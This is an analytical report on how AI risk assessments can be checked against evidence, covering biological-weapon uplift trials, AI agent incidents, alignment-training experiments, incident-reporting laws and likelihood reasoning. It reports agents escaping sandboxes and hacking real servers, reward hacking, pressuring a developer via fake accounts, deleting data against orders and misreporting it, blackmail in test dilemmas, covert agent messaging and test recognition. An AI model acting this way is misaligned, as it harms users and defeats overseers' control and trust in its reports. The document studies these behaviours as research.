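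AI can also raise the risk of an attack without making the hardest step any easier. Suppose a plotter has a 20% chance of making a workable plan, a 2% chance of managing the laboratory work and a 10% chance of completing the remaining steps. The chance of a successful attack is 1 in 2,500. If AI raises the chance of a workable plan to 80% and changes nothing else, the chance of success becomes 1 in 625. The plotter would still almost certainly fail at the laboratory work, but the risk has quadrupled. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the plotter would go ahead either way.

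Medical researchers can test a surrogate by comparing its results with deaths across many trials. For biological weapons, researchers can only ask people to estimate how a surrogate result changes the risk of catastrophe. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the Active Site trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks. The median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters evidently thought that a fivefold improvement in the lab would lead to a much smaller increase in outbreaks, but no data exist to test that judgment.

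Their predictions of the trial's results give some reason for caution. Every group of forecasters had a median that was too high. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40% for the AI group, and people with a strong forecasting record did best, at 16%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it.

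### Precaution and its critics

AI companies have mostly chosen to act before the evidence is clear. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards to keep the model from helping people develop weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution, because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training do so.

Anthropic took the same approach in September 2026 with Claude Mythos 5.1. It said it was hard to be certain whether the model could significantly help such people produce known chemical or biological weapons, so it "conservatively" treated the model as if it could. The company judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

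This policy can be reasonable even if the danger is unlikely. For example, if there is a 10% chance that an unprotected model would double a 0.3% annual risk of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, leaving it unprotected adds an expected 30 deaths a year. But safeguard filters also block legitimate scientists, and some of the research they delay could save lives. Nobody has measured this harm well enough to compare it with the expected deaths from an outbreak.

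Sceptics reply that the tests measure knowledge, while the real obstacles are materials and tacit skill, the practical ability people learn by doing. Aum's failure supports this view, as does Active Site's trial, in which about 94% of participants did not complete the core tasks even with a free laboratory. METR accepts that the trial suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from exam scores.

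Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that relying on tacit skill as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to make a bomb. Making explosives is different from growing a pathogen, so the comparison is only suggestive. Active Site's data are more relevant. More than half of the beginners without AI learned to keep human cells alive, which specialists had expected to depend heavily on tacit skill, and five of them completed all three core tasks. Tacit skill is a serious obstacle, but some beginners can overcome it within weeks.

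A separate criticism is that the trials study the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI will make trained biologists dangerous before it does the same for novices. The cases Anthropic reported in 2026 fit this view, since they involved working scientists. Anthropic had also said in June that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

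The evidence on how much AI helps experts is mostly their own opinions. In tests of Mythos 5.1, biologists gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for helpfulness, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time. Of three chemists, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. Anthropic also found that people who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, which suggests that experts can use it more effectively than beginners.

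*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably cannot replace the rarest experts. But it criticises Anthropic for relying on possibly fewer than ten specialists and for disclosing no independent check of its biological and chemical findings. It also notes that one automated test may have understated what the model can do, because the human competitors may have had two to ten times its resources.

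A randomised trial with trained biologists would provide better evidence, but METR expects such trials to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research that could be dangerous needs closer supervision. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, even though its tasks were standard and harmless.

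## Misbehaviour in tests and in use as evidence about AI conduct

Laboratory trials with novices measure what an AI model could help a person do. Developers also need to know how a model behaves when it works alone with access to files, passwords and other people's computers. No AI agent is known to have caused a catastrophe by overstepping its instructions, but agents have deleted data, broken into real systems and misreported their work. It is uncertain whether these smaller acts predict severe ones, and whether training that removes them also removes the risk of severe ones.

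### How a small overstep could lead to a severe one

Whether an agent's misbehaviour points to more serious harm later depends on why it misbehaved. If it made a simple mistake, better models should make that mistake less often. If training taught it to finish tasks by forbidden means, a more capable model with the same habit could do more damage. A model hiding an aim of its own might commit no small offences, so a clean record would be little reassurance.

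The best-documented case of small oversteps before a larger one is OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the sequence. In May 2026 an OpenAI team noticed that agents in a testing environment had reached the internet without permission, and that one was using an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the message board, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

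OpenAI also found that its training may have encouraged this conduct. During one training run, agents increasingly exploited flaws in their environment when the tools they were meant to use did not work, and some earned rewards for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead broke into the original, copied the answer and received credit.

This is fairly strong evidence that small oversteps can forecast larger ones when both come from the same habit. But OpenAI picked out the warnings in hindsight, and without a count of similar oversteps that didn't lead to a breach, nobody can estimate how often they do. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so the case is better evidence about models asked to hack than about models asked to fix a spreadsheet.

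In another hacking test, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

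### Data lost in ordinary use

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an app with it. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. The loss was small because he could, but an agent with the same tendency to ignore instructions and give false accounts of the damage could do permanent harm in a system without backups.

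The same month, Google's coding tool Gemini CLI destroyed a user's files while moving them to a new folder. The command to create the folder had failed, but the agent did not check. It moved the files one after another to the nonexistent folder, and each overwrote the one before. The agent was doing what the user had asked, so the incident is evidence of carelessness but is almost no evidence of whether a model would defy or deceive anyone.

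In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud services, according to a *Financial Times* report the following February. Engineers had let the agent make changes, and it decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad access rights and said any tool or person could have caused the same problem. If so, the case is better evidence about how much access companies give agents than about the agents' conduct. Access still matters to a forecast of severe harm because it determines how much damage a bad decision can do.

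In a June progress report, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, charted incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how deceptive it was. These scales separate Replit's case from Google's, which a count of lost databases would not. But they describe the agent's conduct, whereas a nuclear precursor score estimates how likely the event was to end in disaster. To estimate that for an AI incident, analysts would also need to know what else the agent could reach and what would have stopped it.

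### Training on the test and training more broadly

Anthropic has tested how far training against one kind of misconduct carries over to others. In earlier research, it put models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model had access to company emails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail the engineer.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave different kinds of further training to Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. They then measured how often each version misbehaved in three dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Tokens, the unit in the table, are words or pieces of words.

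| Further training | Amount of text | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well and discusses its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

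The last two versions did equally well in the three dilemmas but differed in a broader automated audit of conduct that Kutasov and colleagues also ran. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misconduct in the audit, while the version trained to give advice had the best overall score. The same pattern appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training.

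The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. To produce the training conversations, Claude drafted an answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely lower than with no further training.

In a separate experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The advantage from similar training persisted after later reinforcement learning.

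Kutasov and colleagues think the original misconduct came from a gap in training. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations, so a model in charge of an email account may have fallen back on what it had learned from science fiction. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. The researchers do not fully understand why the broader training works, and they tested it mainly on small and medium-sized models.

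Training on similar dilemmas can also make the test less useful. Suppose 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones would pass a blackmail test that their developers had not trained them for. If a model were initially equally likely to be safe or dangerous, a pass would lower the probability that it is dangerous from 50% to 17%. If training on similar dilemmas raised the share of dangerous models that pass to 90%, a pass would lower that probability only to 49%. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much less common.

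### Where the comparison with a drug breaks down

Training on similar dilemmas resembles a drug that improves a blood test without treating the disease. The audit showed no benefit from this training but no harm either, so it did not produce the surrogate paradox. The broader training looks more like a drug that treats the disease, though the comparison is imperfect in several ways.

The most important difference is that nobody has observed the final outcome, so Kutasov and colleagues could only compare one set of tests with another. Their broader training is like a drug that improves two markers. That is better than improving one, but it does not establish that the drug saves lives. They acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose catastrophic action.

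Other tests have found different kinds of misconduct. After reporting progress on blackmail, Anthropic published workplace simulations in which some AI agents altered records, hid a change to computer code or mislabelled a transcript. A model that never blackmails anyone in the blackmail test could still do any of these.

Unlike a patient's cholesterol level, a model's behaviour may also improve because the model recognises that it is being tested. In the follow-up to the Mythos 5 incident, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models noticed they were in a test. Cotra (2026) argues more generally, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that it is hard to tell whether a company's training made its models safer or simply taught them to do well on the company's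 tests.

AI researchers have two advantages over drug researchers. They can train exact copies of one model in different ways, so the groups they compare are identical at the start. The minor act they observe can also be the same kind of act as the severe one. An agent that deletes a customer list against orders is doing what it would do if it deleted a hospital's records, whereas extra heartbeats are a different kind of event from death.

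### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic uses tests of conduct as part of its case that its models are safe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and expects little harm from the misconduct it already knows about. It considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment it has missed. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

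Anthropic gives four reasons for rating the danger "very unlikely": its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to cause misalignment, its study of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Based on two of these, it rates the danger "unlikely", and based on the other two, "somewhat unlikely". Combining them justifies a stronger conclusion only if they do not share a weakness. If models often recognise tests, for example, the evidence from both earlier and current models could be misleading. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies change suddenly as they grow.

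Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

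Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious criticism because a low-risk result is weak evidence of safety if dangerous models would often get one too. For example, if 95% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones would get a low-risk result, that result would lower the estimated probability that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 7%.

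METR's main reason for agreement, limited ability, is also short-lived. It is good evidence that a model cannot cause a catastrophe this year, but no evidence about what a stronger model with the same tendencies would do. Alignment tests could provide that evidence if they were reliable, but METR found them inadequate for this purpose.

For its review, METR relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and it described its work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

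### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about its work. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always disclose its actions accurately. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it went beyond its instructions without checking back with the user.

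OpenAI acted on a surrogate when it stopped the release because of test results rather than harm to the public. The link between small deceptions and severe harm is unproven, but the decision was reasonable. A developer who holds back a model because of a bad test result mostly risks losing time and sales, whereas a regulator who approves a drug because of a good marker may expose patients to a hidden danger. The behaviour tested also matters in itself, because an agent that exceeds its authority and hides the fact is a problem for its user even if no disaster follows.

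Nobody will find out whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused serious harm in public use, so the decision cannot be used to check the tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the company corrected the earlier faults by training on cases like those in the failed tests, good results on the same tests would be weak evidence that the new model is safer. Good results on tests kept out of training would be stronger evidence.

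### From test samples to millions of uses

Even a large test can miss behaviour that would appear many times in public use. OpenAI compared two earlier models on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of an improvement in everyday coding. But if a particular kind of severe act never occurred in the 54,000 tasks, the rule of three implies that its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 18,000, or about 5,600 times in 100 million tasks.

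In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues proposed narrowing this gap by estimating the probability that each test prompt would produce the unwanted behaviour. They did this either by running the prompt many times or by calculating how likely the model was to give a particular answer. A prompt with a one in a million chance of a harmful answer would look harmless in an ordinary test that ran it once, but its estimated probability helps to show how the risk rises among the worst prompts.

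The method then uses extreme value theory, as the Zurich study did for aircraft, to estimate how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. In simplified form:

−log(*p*) ≈ *c* × *n*^(−*a*)

Here *p* is the probability of misbehaviour for the worst of *n* prompts, and analysts estimate *c* and *a* from the worst prompts in the test. Suppose the worst of 1,000 test prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, so that −log₁₀(*p*) is 6. If each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies this figure by 0.8, three such increases, to a million prompts, reduce it to 3.1. The worst of the million prompts would produce the behaviour about once in 1,200 tries.

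Small errors in the slope greatly change the estimated rate. The worst prompt would produce the behaviour about once in 110 tries if the multiplier were 0.7, but about once in 24,000 tries if it were 0.9.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemistry and seeking power. They could check the forecasts directly because running more prompts is inexpensive and harms nobody, whereas nuclear analysts cannot run a reactor for another 100,000 years to check theirs. The forecasts worked for sets of prompts up to about a thousand times as large as the test. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. This is accurate enough for a developer to predict that a behaviour will appear after release, but often too rough to estimate how many people will encounter it.

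The method assumes that test prompts resemble what people will ask after release. Users who search for weaknesses will find prompts that cause misbehaviour faster than the curve predicts. The curve could also miss a behaviour that appears only in an unusual situation the test didn't include, just as distances between aircraft reveal little about whether a pilot is watching the wrong plane. The method also forecasts only the model's behaviour, not the amount of harm that results.

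Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases among about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and the fourth in a set that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as severe.

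Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic's first search found about one incident per 47,000 transcripts and the wider scan found about one per 120 million. These rates do not contradict one another, because the models, tasks and definitions of an incident differed. But a forecast based on any one rate would be badly wrong in the other settings.

To forecast incidents in public use, analysts therefore need to know both how often a model will face each kind of situation and how it behaves there. If one task in a million resembled AISI's test and models overstepped in 21% of those, 100 million tasks would produce about 21 incidents. If one task in 10,000 resembled it, there would be about 2,100. Based on the 43 runs, the rate of overstepping is between roughly 10% and 36%, a range that changes the forecast less than fourfold. Uncertainty about how often such situations arise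 changes the forecast a hundredfold, and more runs of the same test would not reduce that uncertainty.

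## Who reports AI incidents and how complete the record is

Forecasts of how AI models will behave in public use depend on the record of their past behavior, which is incomplete as of December 2026. California and the European Union require AI developers to report serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027. These laws mainly cover events that have already done harm, so a near miss usually becomes public only if a company, a victim or an outside researcher chooses to describe it.

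### What the laws require

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
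| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Publication | Anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 | Nothing yet | The reporting article does not require any |

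California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
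- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes a death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the last of these can cover a near miss. If a thief copied the weights of a dangerous model, no report would be required until somebody was hurt. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

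Developers with revenue above $500 million must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries could mention near misses, but they are confidential, and the law does not require them to list events. Reporting is optional for models below the computing threshold, however capable they are. The state's technology department must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definition that sets this threshold.

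New York and Illinois have adopted the same four categories, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The law firm Wiley describes New York's shorter deadline in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and another firm, Davis Polk, describes the office that will run the scheme.

The EU's definition also depends on harm, but its threshold is lower. According to Latham & Watkins, an incident is serious if it causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Companies that sign it have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five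 for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm.

### How the laws handled the first incidents

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of California's AI safety law. State officials said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Arnold and Llerena consider the law unclear on this point. OpenAI's agents used stolen information to pass a test, but it is uncertain whether they tried to hide this from the company. The hardest condition to meet is that the incident increased catastrophic risk, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

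KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason, that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was measuring hacking ability and did not intend an attack on a real company.

Arnold and Llerena make the more basic criticism that a developer must judge whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased before it knows whether it has to report. Regulators want reports partly to help answer those same questions. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures, even if no one is harmed.

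OpenAI disclosed the breach to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this disclosure but may not cover similar incidents in future. OpenAI has also filed a report about agents that used a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another for two months. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, this happened in the spring, and OpenAI confirmed it in September after researchers uncovered it. The European Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it promptly.

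Little else is public. California exempts individual reports from public records requests, and its first summary is not due until January 2027. Both developers and the public can submit reports through the state's portal, but the Cal OES page that links to it, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, does not list how many have been received.

The rules are likely to change. After the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

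### Company reports and news databases

AI companies publish two main kinds of voluntary record. Threat reports describe users the company caught misusing its models, and system cards describe tests of a new model, usually at its release. Both can include near misses that no law covers, such as the biological research cases Anthropic reported in 2026. But the company decides where to look and what to publish, and a system card issued at release cannot include later incidents.

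A company's silence is weak evidence that nothing happened. In July 2026, KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed models escaping their test environments, and warned that other developers might have had similar incidents. It later emerged that Google and Meta had also had such incidents.

Two public databases rely mostly on the press. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone. These usually link to news stories, and editors decide which submissions to include. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to find and classify relevant news stories. It covers incidents that led to harm and also hazards, which are events that could have done so.

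These databases are useful for finding examples, and their definitions are broader than California's. But a chatbot that insults a celebrity is more likely to make the news than an agent that disables a monitoring tool inside a company and is stopped an hour later.

### Lessons from nuclear and aviation reporting

American nuclear plants must report events that are fairly easy to recognise. Since 1984, for example, they have had to file a detailed report on every event involving an emergency reactor shutdown, even if it did no harm. Sattison writes that the reports follow a standard format and that regulators question anything unclear. This system captures equipment failures well but is less suited to finding out why a tired operator misread an instrument.

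The Aviation Safety Reporting System is better at capturing such mistakes. It began in 1976, after a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

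Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the information. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not fine them or suspend their licence, although it can still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

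People can therefore describe their own mistakes fairly freely, but the system misses events that nobody notices or bothers to report. Near Reagan National Airport, for example, radar recorded far more close passes than people reported to the system.

The AI laws make reporting compulsory, as nuclear rules do, but AI companies have no equivalent of the government inspectors stationed at nuclear plants. California's reporting deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring may have little to report. In July, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. The maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

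AI companies also lack the protection pilots have when they report incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission says reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a company that reports one could still be penalized. In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging inadequate safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The suit may be justified, but other companies could conclude that they are better off keeping incidents quiet. Immunity, however, would weaken companies' incentive to prevent incidents. Pilots have a stronger personal reason to be careful, since a crash could kill them too.

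Even a complete set of California reports would contain too little information to score incidents the way nuclear analysts do. A report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list what else analysts would need to know about the Hugging Face breach, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar incidents had happened before.

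### Which events people leave out

Incident records can be incomplete even when workers are protected from punishment. *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* (van der Schaaf and Kanse, 2004) studied a Dutch chemical plant whose staff filed about two reports a day and did not fear punishment. Yet they hardly ever reported mistakes they had made and then corrected on their own.

To find out why, the researchers asked operators on one of the plant's five shifts to keep confidential diaries for 15 working days. Twenty-one operators recorded 33 mistakes they had made and corrected. They said they would have reported only three of these (9%) to the plant's usual scheme. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 24%.

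On average, the operators thought the unreported mistakes could have had consequences as serious as those of the incidents people normally reported. They said they had stayed silent because there was nothing to learn, because the scheme was not meant for such events, or because they had fixed the problem and no harm remained. None of them gave fear or shame as a reason, which surprised some managers.

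Van der Schaaf and Kanse cite a study by Lawton and Parker, who found that health workers were more likely to report an event if it had harmed a patient, and that near misses were likely to go unreported. AI developers may also leave an incident unreported if they stopped the agent before it did any damage. California's law reinforces this tendency by making harm a condition of most reports.

Leaving out harmless events also inflates estimates of how dangerous a near miss is. Suppose 1,000 AI agents break out of their test environments and 10 of them cause harm. If companies report 90% of the harmful cases and 9% of the harmless ones, the record will contain 9 harmful cases and 89 harmless ones. Analysts would conclude that about 9% of breakouts cause harm, when the true figure is 1%.

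### When reports rise but danger falls

The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. If that share changes, the reports can move in the opposite direction from the danger:

| | Events | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Second year | 50 | 40% | 20 |

Events have halved, but reports have doubled because reporting has improved. Anyone who looked only at the reports would think the danger was growing. Reports can also fall while events increase, if a lawsuit or a change of management makes people less willing to report.

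Analysts can correct the count if they know what share of events was reported, but they rarely know it. If the share in the second year could be anywhere from 15% to 60%, 20 reports could mean 33 to 133 events. That range includes the first year's 100, so analysts can't tell whether the danger rose or fell.

A second source can help estimate the total number of events. Suppose a separate search of computer logs finds 15 of the second year's events, and 6 of them are also among the 20 reports. The reports therefore captured 40% of the events in the logs. If they captured the same share of all events, the total is 20 ÷ 0.4, or 50. This method works only if the two sources are independent. Two databases that rely on newspapers will tend to contain the same events, which makes the estimate too low. If 12 of the 15 events appeared in both sources, the estimate would fall to 25, half the true number.

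New laws will make AI incident counts harder to compare over time. If California starts requiring reports of near misses, its total will probably rise even if models behave no worse. Analysts could partly correct for this by separately counting the events that the old rules would also have covered. Adding up different governments' figures could also count the same incident more than once, because a developer may have to report it to California, New York, Illinois and the EU. California will anonymise its summary, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether its incidents also appear in other governments' figures.

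## Which AI events could validate a danger assessment and how they could mislead

Many AI incidents have little bearing on whether a danger assessment was right, so even a complete list of incidents would not settle the question. For example, a coding agent is about equally likely to make a careless mistake whether or not the same model could help someone build a weapon.

### AI compared with reactors, aircraft and drugs

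| Case | Position on the causal path | Are the remaining steps known? | Is the record complete? | Has anyone observed the final outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failures at US reactors | On the path | Mostly, from a model of each plant | Nearly, for equipment, but not for operators' mistakes | Yes, in a few core damage accidents |
| Close passes near Reagan airport | On the path | No, because they depended on what the pilots could see | Yes on radar, but not in people's reports | Yes, once |
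| Extra heartbeats after a heart attack | Probably on the path, but the drugs also did harm that the heartbeats did not reveal | Not before the trial | Yes, within the trial | Yes |
| Blood pressure | On the path to stroke | Yes, for types of drug already tested | Yes, within trials | Yes, in many trials |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | On the path if the attackers want to cause disruption | No | No | No long regional loss of power or water |
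| AI help with biological weapons | Exams and laboratory trials cover only some of the steps | Only through expert judgment | No | No |
| Oversteps by AI agents | Uncertain, because it depends on why the agent misbehaved | No | No | No |

An AI-assisted attack, like a reactor accident, requires several steps, so events in which only some of them happen could in principle help to estimate the risk. But AI has no agreed accident model, whereas reactor analysts agree on what core damage is and on most of the failures that lead to it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that even the two most consensus-based definitions of "loss of control" over AI cover different outcomes and timescales. They warn that these differences could lead people to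 raise the alarm over minor events and misjudge real warnings.

A reactor also stays much the same for decades, so a pump failure this year is evidence about next year's risk, but AI developers replace their models within months. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* notes that even in medicine, a surrogate's performance may change from one group of patients to another. AI developers partly allow for change with safety buffers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes setting a test's alarm level below the dangerous level by a margin measured in months or in computing power. A six-month buffer fails if one new model brings a year's worth of progress.

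Like the aviation regulator before the Reagan collision, AI companies hold detailed logs that they could search for near misses. A close pass between aircraft has one obvious bad outcome, a collision, but an agent that breaks into a server could go on to do many different things, or nothing.

The comparison with drug trials fits best when a developer changes a model and cites a better test score. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) treats each change to an AI product as a drug trial, with the test score as the marker and users' behaviour as the outcome. A test can meet Prentice's condition within every trial and still not predict which changes help users. In 183 experiments from the website Upworthy, scores predicted outcomes so weakly that Schultzberg's decision rule sent every change to a live trial. Companies can check how well scores predict an outcome that is common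 and harmless, such as whether a customer's problem gets solved, but they cannot do this for a mass-casualty attack.

### A hypothetical example with likelihood ratios

Suppose an assessor puts the probability that a new model gives attackers serious help at 20%. Over the next year, the assessor watches for an attack in which investigators conclude that the model supplied a crucial step. The probability of such an attack is 50% if the model gives serious help. If it does not, the probability is still 10%, because investigators sometimes make mistakes.

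| What the assessor sees | Calculation | New probability of serious help |
|---|---|---|
| The event | (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) | 56% |
| No event, when every event is reported | (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) | 12% |
| No event, when one in ten is reported | (0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.99) | 19% |

Poor reporting makes the absence of a report almost worthless as evidence, but it does not weaken the evidence from a report. If one event in ten becomes public, whether or not the model is dangerous, a report still has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the probability of danger to 56%. The absence of a report has a ratio of 0.96, compared with 0.56 under full reporting.

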